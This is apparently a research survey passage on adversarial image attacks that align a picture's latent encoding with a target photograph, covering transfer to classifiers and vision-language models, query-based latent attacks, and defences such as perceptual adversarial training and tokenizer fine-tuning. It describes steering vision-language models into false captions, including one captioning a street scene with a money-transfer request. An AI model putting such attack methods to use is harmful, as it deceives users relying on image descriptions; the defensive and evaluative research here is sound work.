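Attackers already use image-to-image alignment against vision-language models, which describe pictures or answer questions about them. *Beyond Random Starts* (2026) states the usual problem in almost the same way as for the VQ-VAE attack, but with public vision encoders instead of the VQ-VAE and an L∞ budget instead of the perceptual penalty. The attacker wants a hidden model to describe the source as if it showed the target. Later attacks align different regions of the image, transformed copies or several target pictures at once.

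The public encoders are usually contrastive. The best known, CLIP, was trained on captioned pictures with the same kind of loss that UniTok adds to reconstruction. Pictures of sea lions tend to have similar captions, so this loss favors placing them close together, which the loss of a VQ-VAE trained only for reconstruction does not.

Researchers now test such attacks on commercial systems. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) covers six open vision-language models and three commercial ones, and uses GPT-4 to judge whether the attack succeeded. For comparison, it adapts two attacks on image classifiers by replacing their classification loss with one that aligns the image with a target embedding. The optimisation can therefore stay much the same when the goal changes from a label to an embedding, except that an encoder now supplies the target.

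Success is easier on these models than on a classifier with 1,000 labels. Sun and colleagues asked two of them, Qwen-VL and LLaVA, whether the target class was present in GAKer's images. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and targets from the 800 untrained classes, Qwen-VL wrongly answered yes 52.6% of the time and LLaVA 56.5%, compared with 8.2% and 7.0% for unaltered images. But they failed to recognise the original class in only 33.8% and 23.4% of cases, so they must sometimes have accepted both classes. A classifier has to choose one label, and when Sun and colleagues used CLIP itself as a classifier, the same attack produced the target label only 4.4% of the time.

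Moving an image's embedding towards a target class may also not be enough to make the model recognise the image as that class. *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (2026) examines this in CLIP and two versions trained to resist attacks. Its attack moves the embedding towards a description of the target class and away from a description of the image's original class. The VQ-VAE attack has no separate term for moving away from the original class, and its perceptual penalty discourages moving away from it.

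The contrastive results don't apply directly to a VQ-VAE. Many vision-language models process images with CLIP or a similar encoder, so the surrogate and the hidden model often have similar training. It is therefore unclear how much of the transfer comes from the contrastive objective and how much from the similar training.

Li and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the training objective matters, because their autoencoders had the same basic architecture and tiny amount of data. Using labels helped most, but even without labels, training with rotations or shuffled tiles worked better than plain reconstruction.

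Targeted attacks don't require a network trained on labels either. Naseer and colleagues replaced theirs with MoCo, a contrastive encoder trained on unlabelled pictures to produce similar encodings for two altered copies of the same picture and different encodings for different pictures. The generator trained on MoCo's features beat two earlier generators that had used classifiers trained on labels. Its training still used pictures of the target class, so the attacker supplied some class information even though the encoder had none.

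These findings suggest that a VQ-VAE's goal of reproducing the input hurts transfer more than its lack of labels does. If so, attacks computed on UniTok should transfer better than those computed on a tokenizer trained only for reconstruction. Comparing UniTok with and without its semantic loss would be a good test, because it would remove most other differences between tokenizers. VQGAN probably falls in between, because its perceptual loss uses a network usually trained on ImageNet labels, which may pass some class information to the encoder.

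The objective is probably only part of the explanation. A 2026 review, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, finds that both the surrogate's architecture and its training strategy affect transfer. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) studies networks that distinguish real pictures from fabricated ones and finds that transfer depends heavily on how the surrogate and the hidden detector are related. A shared architecture mattered more under one attack, while shared pretraining and training data mattered more under another. The study suggests that a network fine-tuned for a new task keeps many of its old sensitivities.

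That evidence comes from detectors with only two possible answers, so it doesn't show whether a chosen label would transfer. It does suggest that the attack is most likely to work against a classifier built on the same public encoder, because the attacker can inspect the encoder even if the rest of the classifier is hidden.

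## How the method compares with gradient-based attacks

Latent alignment also uses a gradient, but it comes from an autoencoder's encoder instead of a classifier. Here, "gradient-based" refers to attacks that use the classifier's gradient, as it usually does in comparisons with latent attacks.

The two gradients even have the same form. For a classifier with logits Z(x) and probabilities F(x), the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for a target label t is

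J_Zᵀ ( F(x) − uₜ )

where J_Z is the Jacobian of the logits and uₜ is a list with 1 in the place of t and 0 everywhere else. As in the gradient of the latent gap, 2Jᵀ(E(x + δ) − E(xₜ)), a transposed Jacobian turns the remaining error into changes to pixels.

The attacker has less to get right when targeting the classifier than when targeting the encoder. On ImageNet, the classifier's error has 1,000 entries, but the attack succeeds once "sea lion" has the highest logit, whatever the exact values of the other 999. With TiTok-BL128, the encoder's error has 8,192 entries, and the attack tries to shrink all of them, including any that describe the beach.

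| Attack | Source of gradients | Goal | Queries to the hidden classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box PGD | the classifier under attack | a label | none |
| PGD on a surrogate | another classifier | a label | none |
| *Latent Transfer Attack* | a surrogate classifier, through a decoder | any wrong label | none |
| Latent alignment | an encoder and the LPIPS network | a photograph | none |
| Label-only attack | none | a label | often thousands |

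Latent alignment clearly requires less access than white-box PGD, but its access advantage over PGD on a surrogate is small because public classifiers are easy to get. That advantage would matter most if the hidden classifier had a class that no public classifier has, such as a particular machine part. The surrogate would then have no logit for the attacker to raise, but the attacker could still use a photograph of the part as the target. However, they could also do this without an autoencoder, by aligning the attacked image with that photograph in a public classifier's hidden layers, as CD-MTA does.

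### When the encoder is part of the classifier

Bhagwatkar and colleagues compared a label-free attack with an end-to-end attack on three classifiers, each built on the tokenizer under attack: a small transformer trained on TiTok's tokens, a linear classifier on FlexTok's tokens, and UniTok, which chose the class whose name best fitted the image. The label-free attack pushed the encoder's output away from its original value, while the end-to-end attack used the correct labels and followed the gradient of the whole classifier's loss. Both ran APGD for 100 iterations on 500 Imagenette photographs.

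At larger budgets the label-free attack usually did about as much damage as the end-to-end one, and at small budgets it was somewhat weaker. This fits the difference in their goals, since knowing which distortions affect the label helps when the budget is small, but a large budget lets the attacker distort the encoding so badly that hardly any classifier could use it.

The same paper's results on other models, in this table, are less favourable to the label-free attack. The figures are accuracy percentages, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

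| Model under attack | No attack | Encoder only, 2/255 | Whole model, 2/255 | Encoder only, 4/255 | Whole model, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniTok, Imagenette | 99.2 | 7.1 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| UniTok, Caltech101 | 85.7 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| FuseLIP-S, Imagenette | 86.0 | 70.7 | 2.6 | 37.8 | 0.0 |
| FuseLIP-B, Imagenette | 93.6 | 70.5 | 2.6 | 37.6 | 0.0 |
| Language model with UniTok | 66.9 | 39.2 | 10.0 | 34.9 | 6.4 |

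Caltech101 is a set of photographs in 101 classes. The last row averages results on three sets of questions about pictures. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap because both whole-model attacks combined several methods. The one on the four classifiers was AutoAttack, and the one on the language model combined three attacks.

But that can hardly explain a difference of 68 percentage points on FuseLIP. FuseLIP-B uses the same TiTok encoder as the small transformer in the first test, where the two attacks were close. The damage an encoder attack does therefore seems to depend a good deal on the network that processes the encoder's output. This is a problem for latent alignment, because its attacker knows nothing about the hidden classifier.

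An attack on the whole model can also control the output more precisely. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues had the language model's gradients, they made it caption a picture of a street with a request to transfer money to a numbered account. With the tokenizer alone, they could only make the caption describe a different picture. This limitation matters less for a classifier with a fixed list of labels, since a photograph of a sea lion matches one label fairly clearly.

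### A latent code guided by a surrogate classifier

Once the hidden classifier takes pixels and shares no parts with the encoder, the most thorough comparison comes from *Latent Transfer Attack* (March 2026), which combines the two approaches. It searches the latent space of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, a VAE without a codebook, but a surrogate classifier's loss guides the search. It is untargeted. With S as the surrogate, D as the decoder and y as the correct label, its objective is

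minimise over z: − meanᵣ ℓ( S(r(D(z))), y ) + λ · meanᵢ max( 0, |D(z)ᵢ − xᵢ| − ε )

The first term makes the correct label less likely. ℓ is the cross-entropy, and r randomly resizes and crops the decoded picture. Each step averages over four of these random versions so that the attack doesn't depend on one exact image size. The decoder outputs 256 by 256 pixels, while many classifiers take 224 by 224. The second term penalises only the part of a colour value's change that exceeds ε. The defaults are ε = 16/255 and λ = 10.

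The search starts from the photograph's code and runs for 150 steps. Every ten steps, the attack slightly blurs the difference between the current code and the original one, which removes small artefacts.

The tests used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and nine classifiers, including the surrogate. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the attack succeeded 89.9% of the time on average, compared with a reported 83.4% for P2FA, which the paper names as the best earlier attack. The paper's table gives another attack, BFA, an average of 82.7%, but its individual results average 83.9%, which puts it ahead of P2FA and narrows the new attack's lead from 6.5 to 6.0 percentage points. All these averages include ResNet-50, where the attack was white-box. Without it, the new attack averages 88.7% and BFA 82.2%.

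The table groups the unseen classifiers by type and adds the paper's measures of visible change and running time. All results use ResNet-50 as the surrogate. P2FA and BFA distort the surrogate's internal features, GI-FGSM is a many-step version of FGSM, and DiffAttack uses a diffusion model. "Judged original" is the share of answers in which people thought an altered image was unaltered.

| Attack | Success, four CNNs | Success, four transformers | PSNR | LPIPS | Judged original | Seconds per image |
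|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2FA | 94.5% | 68.1% | 26.9 dB | 0.232 | 11.5% | 22.7 |
| BFA | 91.6% | 72.8% | 26.9 dB | 0.271 | not tested | 2.2 |
| GI-FGSM | 62.9% | 29.6% | 25.9 dB | 0.323 | 19.2% | 0.5 |
| DiffAttack | 50.0% | 41.9% | 23.3 dB | 0.124 | 57.0% | 68.4 |
| *Latent Transfer Attack* | 90.9% | 86.5% | 22.3 dB | 0.235 | 19.0% | 38.1 |

The new attack outperformed the gradient-based attacks only on transformers. Its largest gain was on ViT-B/16, where it succeeded 71.3% of the time, compared with 49.5% for BFA. P2FA did better on all four convolutional networks (CNNs), which resemble the surrogate, so searching a latent space did not help there.

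The attack's lead varies across the other surrogates. With ResNet-152, the attack beat P2FA by only 1.8 points on average, while with VGG-16 it reached 98.4%, compared with 79.3% for the best earlier attack.

DiffAttack also uses a generative model but transferred worse than most of the pixel attacks, so using a generative model is not enough to make an attack transfer well.

### Which part of the attack does the work

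The ablation repeats the ResNet-50 test with parts of the attack switched off. Encoding and decoding each photograph without an attack, as a control, counted as a success 10.2% of the time, so roughly the first ten percentage points of any success rate here require no adversarial change. The classifiers might also make some of these errors on the original photographs.

Optimising the code with none of the extras raised the average success rate to 96.8%, above the full attack's 89.9%, but image quality was much worse, with an LPIPS of 0.369. Adding the blur lowered LPIPS to 0.204 and success to 82.0%. Adding the random resizing as well raised success to 90.3%.

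The paper's claim that the resizing contributes most to transfer holds only when the blur is on. Without the blur, the resizing added just 1.3 points.

The frequency analysis used a Fourier transform to split each attack's changes to 100 photographs into fine detail and slow variations across the image. The latent attack's changes were concentrated in the slow variations much more than those of the pixel attacks. The paper argues that this is why the latent attack transfers to transformers, because different architectures share features at that scale.

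The argument is plausible, but these tests don't settle it. If fine detail contributed little to transfer, blurring the code shouldn't have reduced transfer by 15 points. But the blur also made the whole change smaller, so the drop may come from the smaller size rather than the loss of fine detail. A better test would filter the changes from P2FA and the latent attack to the same frequency band, scale them to the same size, and compare their transfer.

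The ablation is discouraging for latent alignment in one respect, because most of the ablated attack's effectiveness comes from the surrogate classifier's loss, which latent alignment doesn't have. The surrogate provides the direction for the search through the autoencoder's latent space.

### Whether the budgets were equal

*Latent Transfer Attack* states a budget of 16/255, the same as for many pixel attacks, but its images exceed that budget. PSNR shows this without any access to the images themselves:

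PSNR = 20 · log₁₀( 255 / RMS )

RMS is the root-mean-square change per colour value, in steps out of 255. If no value changes by more than 16 steps, the RMS cannot exceed 16, so PSNR must be at least 20 · log₁₀(255/16) = 24.05 dB. The default attack averages 22.26 dB, an RMS of about 19.7 steps, so a typical image must contain changes larger than the 16-step budget allows. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the average is 18.75 dB, or about 29 steps. The 98.4% success rate therefore came with changes about as large as those to the pug photograph that Liu and colleagues sent to Clarifai.

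Encoding and decoding an image alone gives a PSNR of 25.98 dB, or an RMS error of about 12.8/255. That is compatible with a budget of 16/255, although individual values may still exceed it. Budgets of 8/255 and 4/255 require at least 30.1 dB and 36.1 dB, respectively. The paper found almost the same success rate, about 89.5% to 89.9%, at every budget it tested from 4/255 to 32/255, and concludes that smaller budgets work about as well. At 4/255 and 8/255, however, the reconstruction alone exceeds the limit.

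The penalty is too weak to act as a bound. If every colour value went 8 steps over the budget, the penalty would be 10 × 8/255, or about 0.31. Cutting the correct label's probability from 10% to 1% raises the cross-entropy by 2.3, so going over the budget improves the objective far more than the penalty worsens it.

The comparison still has some value, because L∞ and PSNR poorly reflect how different images look to people. It could be considered fair by LPIPS, since the latent attack's images were about as far from the originals as P2FA's and closer than BFA's.

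The latent attack did less well in the user study. Eight people saw one image at a time, without the original beside it, and said whether it was original or modified. They judged 50 unaltered photographs and 50 altered ones from each of four attacks. They called 91.5% of the unaltered photographs original, but only 19.0% of the latent attack's images. GI-FGSM's rate was practically the same at 19.2%, a difference of one answer in 400. DiffAttack's images passed for originals 57.0% of the time, but they transferred worst to the CNNs.

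People therefore recognized about four-fifths of the latent attack's images as altered. Such images can still be adversarial examples, but an attacker who needs to avoid suspicion gains little by using the latent attack instead of GI-FGSM.

The reconstruction problem affects any attack that submits a decoder's output, including the variant of latent alignment that changes the code. The pixel variant avoids this problem by adding δ to the original photograph, so it can stay within an exact L∞ budget.

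### Time per image

*Latent Transfer Attack* took 38 seconds per image on a V100 data-centre GPU, about 70 times as long as GI-FGSM. Each of its 150 steps requires one forward and backward pass through the decoder and four through the surrogate.

The pixel variant of latent alignment needs neither the decoder nor the four resized copies. At each step, it runs the encoder and the LPIPS network forwards and backwards. Each step therefore takes less compute, but an attack may need many more steps. Bhagwatkar and colleagues used 2,000 iterations to change UniTok's captions.

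They also timed a related task, adversarial training of the TiTok encoder behind FuseLIP-S. Each training step ran APGD for ten steps and then updated the network's weights. A training step took 1.17 seconds per sample for the encoder alone and 2.56 seconds for the whole classifier. The encoder has 25.8 million of the full model's 68 million parameters, so one would expect roughly this reduction in time.

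An attacker without access to the classifier, though, would compare the encoder with a surrogate. A ResNet-50 surrogate has about as many parameters as this encoder, so using the encoder would save little computation. The saving is significant when the alternative is to compute gradients through a large language model, which can have 10 to 100 times as many parameters as its tokenizer.

Some attackers do most of the computation in advance. *Latent Danger Zone* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a diffusion model to change a photograph's latent code so that the decoded picture fools a classifier. The training data comes from white-box attacks on a VGG network and a transformer, together with maps of the image regions each relies on. Once the model is trained, the attacker needs no surrogate for a new picture and at most one query, to check the result. The attack is untargeted, and the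 attacker still needs both classifiers for training.

### Latent attacks that query the classifier

An attacker who can submit images and read the top label has much better information than one who cannot. A label-only attack usually starts from an image that the classifier already gives the target label, then moves it towards the source image while keeping that label. Its success therefore depends on how closely the final image resembles the source.

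Na, Ji and Kim (2022), in *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries*, carry out this search in the latent space of StyleGAN2, a generator of realistic faces. Their Latent-HSJA encodes the source and target faces, starts at the target's code, and solves

minimise over w: ‖w − w_source‖₂, subject to C(G(w)) = t

where G is the generator and C(G(w)) is the label that the hidden classifier returns. The attack estimates a useful direction by submitting slightly different versions of the current face and noting which keep the target label. It takes this procedure from HSJA, an attack that does the same with pixels.

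Latent-HSJA starts from a point known to be past the boundary and searches for the nearest such point to the source. Latent alignment works in the opposite direction, without detecting when it has gone far enough.

Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, address the reconstruction problem. They use an ordinary autoencoder based on VGG-16 and submit

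x′ = x + D(z) − D(E(x))

The last two terms are the difference between two decoded pictures. If the decoder blurs the pug's fur in both, the blur largely cancels, and the original fur remains in x. When z = E(x), the attack returns the original photograph exactly. The search follows semicircles in the latent space. Each starts at the current boundary point and ends at the source's code, so the search never moves further from that code.

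The table shows the average LPIPS distance from the source in targeted attacks. Na and colleagues attacked a network that recognises 307 people, and Khine and colleagues attacked two ImageNet classifiers with 200 pairs of photographs each.

| Hidden classifier | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recogniser | HSJA (pixels) | 0.287 | 0.132 | 0.067 |
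| Face recogniser | Latent-HSJA | 0.119 | 0.061 | 0.053 |
| ResNet-50 | HSJA (pixels) | 0.547 | 0.424 | 0.290 |
| ResNet-50 | Latent Geometric Chords | 0.358 | 0.144 | 0.075 |
| ViT | HSJA (pixels) | 0.513 | 0.297 | 0.172 |
| ViT | Latent Geometric Chords | 0.236 | 0.058 | 0.029 |

Searching in a latent space clearly helps when queries are scarce, but a pixel-space attack can catch up when there are many. By 20,000 queries on the face recogniser, HSJA had reached an LPIPS of 0.029, while Latent-HSJA had stopped improving at 0.049. A generator can only produce certain faces, and the best adversarial image may not be among them.

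The figures also somewhat favor Latent-HSJA. Na and colleagues compared its final face with the generator's reconstruction of the source photograph, which leaves out the reconstruction error, but used the photograph itself for HSJA.

They also attacked Clarifai's celebrity recogniser, with the company's permission. Over five pairs of faces, the average LPIPS after about 20,000 queries was 0.125. At their stated price of $0.001 per query, each image would have cost about $20.

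Khine and colleagues report that their attack makes targeted changes on ResNet-50 six times smaller than earlier methods do, but that figure comes from a comparison with CGBA, the pixel attack on which they based their search. After 10,000 queries, their attack had an average L2 distance of 12.8, compared with 77.9 for CGBA. HSJA, the best pixel attack in the test, reached 21.6, so their attack's distance was about 40% smaller. In untargeted attacks on ViT, CGBA had the smaller L2 distance, 1.7 compared with 3.1, though its LPIPS was higher.

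The paper's comparison with Latent-HSJA on faces is harder to interpret because it reuses scores that Na and colleagues published for a different trained network. The two sets of SIM scores may also measure different things, because the paper describes SIM as structural similarity, whereas Na and colleagues cite a face-recognition method for it.

If the starting code doesn't produce the target label, Khine and colleagues adjust it for up to 50 steps to reduce a cross-entropy loss, which requires gradients from a classifier they don't specify. If it is the hidden classifier under attack, the attack isn't label-only for those images, and if it is another one, the attacker needs a surrogate.

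Neither attack uses a discrete codebook. *Vector Quantization Based Query-Efficient Attack via Direct Preference Optimization* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces VQQAP, which does search a discrete latent space. This makes its search space the closest of the three to that of a VQ-VAE attack. VQQAP samples varied candidates from the space and uses the hidden model's responses to improve the latent vector. Its optimisation borrows from direct preference optimisation, which trains models on pairs of better and worse outputs.

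Even a few queries would help latent alignment. An attacker could run it with ten values of λ, or with ten photographs of sea lions, submit the ten results, and keep the least altered one that the classifier labels "sea lion". This only works if at least one result transfers. The attack would no longer be no-box, but it would still need far fewer queries than the label-only attacks.

### A fair test

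A fair comparison would start with photographs that every hidden classifier labels correctly and use the same fixed set of target classes for every attack. An attack would count as successful only if the classifier assigned the target label. Each class should have several target photographs, chosen in advance, so that the result doesn't depend on one unusually effective photograph.

An evaluation should compare latent alignment with at least two gradient-based attacks that use an ordinary surrogate classifier. The first raises the target class's logit. The second aligns the same pairs of photographs in one of the surrogate's hidden layers, with the same loss and perceptual penalty. The second comparison matters more because only the network differs. If the second attack outperforms latent alignment, the VQ-VAE is the weak part of the method. If the logit attack outperforms both alignment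 attacks, the problem is using a photograph as the target.

A comparison has to measure how visibly each attack changes the image, because two attacks with the same stated ε can differ as much as P2FA and *Latent Transfer Attack* do. It should run each attack at several strengths and compare success rates at equal perceptual distance from the original photograph, not from its reconstruction. The distance metric should be one that no attack used as a penalty, such as DISTS if the attacks used LPIPS, and human viewers should check its measurements.

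The hidden classifiers should include both CNNs and transformers, and the averages should leave out the surrogate. Whoever runs the test should choose λ, the number of steps and the target photographs without looking at the hidden classifiers' outputs. Otherwise, the query count should include the queries used to make those choices.

Two controls would show how much of the effect comes from the attack. For attacks that submit a decoded picture, one control is to only encode and decode the source. For the pixel variant, a better control is to align the pug with a photograph of something else, such as a teapot, and count how often the classifier still labels the result "sea lion".

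The test also needs enough images to detect a small effect. Chance alone would give the target label about once in 1,000 attempts. If latent alignment's true success rate were 2%, 1,000 pairs would produce about 20 successes, which is easy to distinguish from chance, but 50 pairs would produce only about one.

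## Training classifiers and encoders to resist

The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which the classifier's owner attacks the classifier during training and teaches it to label the attacked images correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced it with FGSM. Mądry and colleagues used PGD and wrote the task as a min-max problem:

min over θ: mean over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε: L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

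Here θ denotes the classifier's weights and L is the loss for the correct label y. The inner maximisation is an untargeted attack on the current weights, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the images the attack produces. With ten PGD steps per batch, each weight update takes about eleven forward-backward passes, compared with one in ordinary training.

In the two-pixel example, suppose the classifier has to tell the source (0.5, 0.5) from the target (0.9, 0.6), and an attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.06. A rule that outputs "target" when the second pixel exceeds 0.55 classifies both images correctly, but the attacker can fool it by raising the source's second pixel to 0.56. A rule that requires the first pixel to exceed 0.65 still works under attack, because the attacker can only raise the source's first pixel to 0.56. Adversarial training therefore favours relying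 on the first pixel.

### What a pixel bound leaves out

Adversarial training aims to make a classifier resist every image in a set, however an attacker finds them. If latent alignment keeps every colour value within 4/255 of the original, a classifier that resisted all changes up to that size would also resist the images latent alignment produces.

An attack limited only by a perceptual penalty can leave the set, because changes that people hardly notice, such as shifting the image by one pixel, can exceed any small pixel bound. In the two-pixel example, latent alignment at λ = 1 raises the first pixel to 0.70, which fools even the adversarially trained rule. At λ = 10 the attack fails, although its change to the second pixel, 0.091, also exceeds the bound. Adversarial training can therefore help against changes outside its bound, but it is not guaranteed to.

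Laidlaw and colleagues measured how well a classifier trained on attacks within a bound resists attacks outside it. They trained a ResNet-50 on L∞ attacks and tested it on ImageNet-100 with several kinds of attack, at strengths that people noticed about equally often. Its accuracy was 55.7% under L∞ attacks but 4.6% under an attack that slightly shifts parts of the image.

These attacks had full access to the classifier, and any wrong label counted as a success, so the figures may understate the classifier's resistance to latent alignment.

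### Training against a perceptual bound

Laidlaw and colleagues propose perceptual adversarial training (PAT), which keeps the min-max problem but replaces the pixel bound with a bound on LPIPS distance. Running their perceptual attack, LPA, in full at every training step would take too long, so they use a faster version that skips the search over λ and the final projection. Some of the resulting images fall outside the bound, which does little harm in training but would make measurements of robustness unreliable. One variant of PAT computes the distance with a fixed AlexNet, while the other uses the classifier's own activations, so its distance measure changes as the classifier learns.

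The table shows percentage accuracy on ImageNet-100. The "All five" column counts an image only if the classifier labels it correctly under each of the five attacks to its left.

| Trained on | No attack | L∞ | L2 | Recolouring | JPEG | Spatial | All five | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 89.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L∞ attacks | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 37.5 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
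| L2 attacks | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 31.2 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| PAT, own activations | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 45.1 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 32.5 | 2.4 |
| PAT, AlexNet | 75.7 | 46.8 | 41.0 | 40.8 | 55.9 | 39.0 | 25.5 | 1.6 |

PAT training uses none of the five attacks. It roughly matches L2 training against L∞, L2 and JPEG attacks, and most of its advantage is against spatial changes and recolouring. Training on L∞ attacks still works best against L∞ attacks. PAT also lowers clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered images, by 13 to 17 points compared with ordinary training.

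Laidlaw and colleagues explain that LPIPS gives similar distances to changes that people notice equally, while pixel distances vary enormously between kinds of change. An L∞ bound wide enough to include spatial shifts would be too wide to train with.

They also tried an alternative to PAT on CIFAR-10, running four kinds of attack at every training step and training on the worst. The resulting classifier withstood all four attacks on 21.4% of images. The two versions of PAT, which took about a quarter of the time to train, did so on 21.9% and 27.8%. However, the version that reached 27.8% classified only 71.6% of unattacked images correctly, compared with 84.0% for the classifier trained on the worst attack.

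PAT seems the best-suited defense against latent alignment with an LPIPS penalty, because it trains on roughly the set of images that attack searches. But the last column of the table shows that this set still contains images that fool the PAT classifier almost every time. The defender has to hope that an attacker guided by an autoencoder won't find them, or will find only ones that get a wrong label other than the attacker's target.

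### Training images from a VQGAN

A 2022 defence used the same family of encoders as the attack. In discrete adversarial training, Mao and colleagues train the classifier on images that a VQGAN has drawn:

x_adv = Q( x + α · ∇L(Q(x), y) )

The method first reconstructs the photograph with the VQGAN, which encodes the image, looks up its codes and decodes them. It then computes the gradient of the classifier's loss at that reconstruction, adds a multiple of this gradient (α = 0.1) to the original photograph, and passes the sum through the VQGAN again. It does not limit how much any pixel may change.

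Computing the exact gradient would require backpropagating through the VQGAN too, which would more than triple the memory and computation. Mao and colleagues instead copy the gradient from the reconstruction directly to the photograph, as if the two were the same image. Their straight-through trick therefore skips the whole autoencoder, not just the codebook lookup.

The table gives percentage accuracy before and after adding this training. The DAmageNet column is the closest to the latent attack because DAmageNet is a ready-made set of adversarial images for testing transfer. Unlike the latent attack, though, it is untargeted, so any wrong label counts as a success for the attack.

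| Classifier | No attack | FGSM | DAmageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 → 76.5 | 12.2 → 30.7 | 5.9 → 14.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.9 → 81.5 | 44.3 → 51.8 | 45.2 → 45.7 |
| ViT-Huge | 86.9 → 87.0 | 60.2 → 63.8 | 64.4 → 70.4 |

Clean accuracy rose slightly, which is unusual for adversarial training. Mao and colleagues think this is because the VQGAN's images stay close to the distribution of real photographs. The robustness gains are less impressive, since FGSM takes only one step and the transfer result on ViT-B/16 barely changed. They also report some improvement under AutoAttack.

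The VQGAN alone does not provide the protection. With α = 0, the classifier trains on plain reconstructions, and it was the least robust of all the settings tested. Codebook size hardly mattered, with accuracy under FGSM at 30.7% for 16,384 codes and 30.5% for 256.

Discrete adversarial training still uses the classifier's gradient to perturb images, so its images differ from those of latent alignment even though the two methods use similar encoders. More recent projects have applied adversarial training to the encoder itself.

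### Fine-tuning a tokenizer

Bhagwatkar and colleagues use their untargeted encoder attack as the inner step of a min-max problem:

min over θ: mean over x of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε: Σᵢ ‖hᵢ(x + δ; θ) − hᵢ(x; θ₀)‖₂² ]

θ₀ stands for the encoder's original weights, which stay fixed, and θ for the weights being trained. The new encoder learns to give the attacked image the embeddings that the old encoder gave the unaltered one. No labels are involved, so any collection of images will do.

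The fixed reference to θ₀ prevents the encoder from becoming stable by giving every image the same output, which would make it useless. It also keeps the new embeddings compatible with the rest of the system, so the owner can swap in the new encoder without retraining the codebook, the decoder, or any classifier or language model.

The match needn't be exact, because the lookup removes small errors. In the toy codebook with codes at 0 and 1, an embedding at 0.05 keeps its code if the attack moves it by less than 0.45.

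Bhagwatkar and colleagues fine-tuned for one epoch on ImageNet, with ten steps of APGD per batch. Because only the encoder changes, each training step took less than half as long as a step of adversarial training on the whole classifier. They tried four training radii (values of ε in the inner attack). The table shows UniTok's percentage accuracy on ImageNet. The whole-model attack is again AutoAttack.

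| Training radius | No attack | Whole model, 2/255 | Whole model, 4/255 | Encoder only, 4/255 | Encoder only, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 67.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4/255 | 66.9 | 31.9 | 10.5 | 62.5 | 17.7 |
| 8/255 | 58.3 | 40.3 | 23.6 | 61.5 | 42.9 |
| 12/255 | 50.4 | 36.5 | 25.6 | 53.0 | 49.8 |
| 16/255 | 42.3 | 32.1 | 23.6 | 44.2 | 43.7 |

Training with a radius of 4/255 barely lowers clean accuracy. Increasing the radius to 8/255 lowers clean accuracy by 8.6 points but raises accuracy under the stronger whole-model attack by 13.1 points. Increasing it again to 12/255 lowers clean accuracy by another 7.9 points and raises accuracy under that attack by only 2.0, while 16/255 lowers both. Some accuracies under the encoder-only attack are higher than the clean ones, probably because the two tests used different samples of images.

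The protection extends to systems that were not involved in the training. A language model that uses UniTok's tokens answered 6.4% of questions about attacked pictures correctly with the original encoder, and 39.4% with the encoder trained at 8/255. On unaltered pictures, its accuracy fell from 66.9% to 59.1%.

Fine-tuning the encoder, the codebook and a classifier together on Imagenette gave higher robustness on that dataset. But when Bhagwatkar and colleagues put the resulting encoder into FuseLIP, clean accuracy on two image-retrieval tests was only 32% and 15%, whereas fine-tuning only the encoder kept it at about 60%. Training on the classifier's loss does not constrain the embeddings to stay compatible with FuseLIP.

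The paper also says that fine-tuning on CC3M, a larger set of captioned pictures, works slightly better than fine-tuning on ImageNet. That looks like a mistake, because the figures it compares match FuseLIP models of two different sizes in its appendix. When the models are the same size, ImageNet gives slightly better results. On the larger model, average clean accuracy is 72.2% with ImageNet and 70.3% with CC3M.

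### How far the encoder tests can be trusted

At 4/255, UniTok with the encoder trained at 8/255 keeps 61.5% accuracy under the encoder-only attack but only 23.6% under AutoAttack. Some gap is expected, because the fine-tuning used the encoder-only attack and AutoAttack uses the labels. But the token counts suggest that the encoder-only attack also misses changes it should have found.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues report that the encoder-only attack, even at 4/255, changed none of the 128 tokens produced by TiTok encoders trained at 8/255 or more. AutoAttack at 4/255 still cut FuseLIP-B's accuracy on Imagenette from 89.6% to 48.8%. Tokens are the only information about the image that FuseLIP receives, so AutoAttack must have changed some of them, and the encoder was evidently less stable than the encoder-only attack suggested.

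This matters for latent alignment, which also attacks only the encoder. Bhagwatkar and colleagues repeated their two targeted tests on the fine-tuned UniTok. The captions still described the fruit, the train and the motorcyclist, and the classifier still gave the correct labels. As with the original UniTok, they report examples but no success rates. The examples also show a small loss of detail, since the original model's caption for the unaltered third picture mentions a police officer and the fine-tuned model's caption mentions only a motorcyclist.

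### Robust autoencoders without a codebook

Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019), in *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, tried to make VAEs resist attacks that aim at a target image, without using adversarial training. They argue that an autoencoder with almost no noise in its codes can give neighbouring codes to unrelated pictures, because nothing in its training prevents this. A small change to the image can then produce a very different reconstruction. Noisier codes overlap, which forces the decoder to turn neighbouring codes into similar pictures.

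They encourage overlap by penalising the total correlation of the codes:

KL( q(z) ‖ Πⱼ q(zⱼ) )

Here q(z) is the distribution of codes over the whole dataset, and q(zⱼ) is the distribution of latent number j alone. The penalty is zero when the latent numbers are independent. A model trained with this penalty, called a β-TCVAE, is harder to attack but reconstructs images less well. Their Seatbelt-VAE adds several layers of latent codes and applies the penalty to the top layer.

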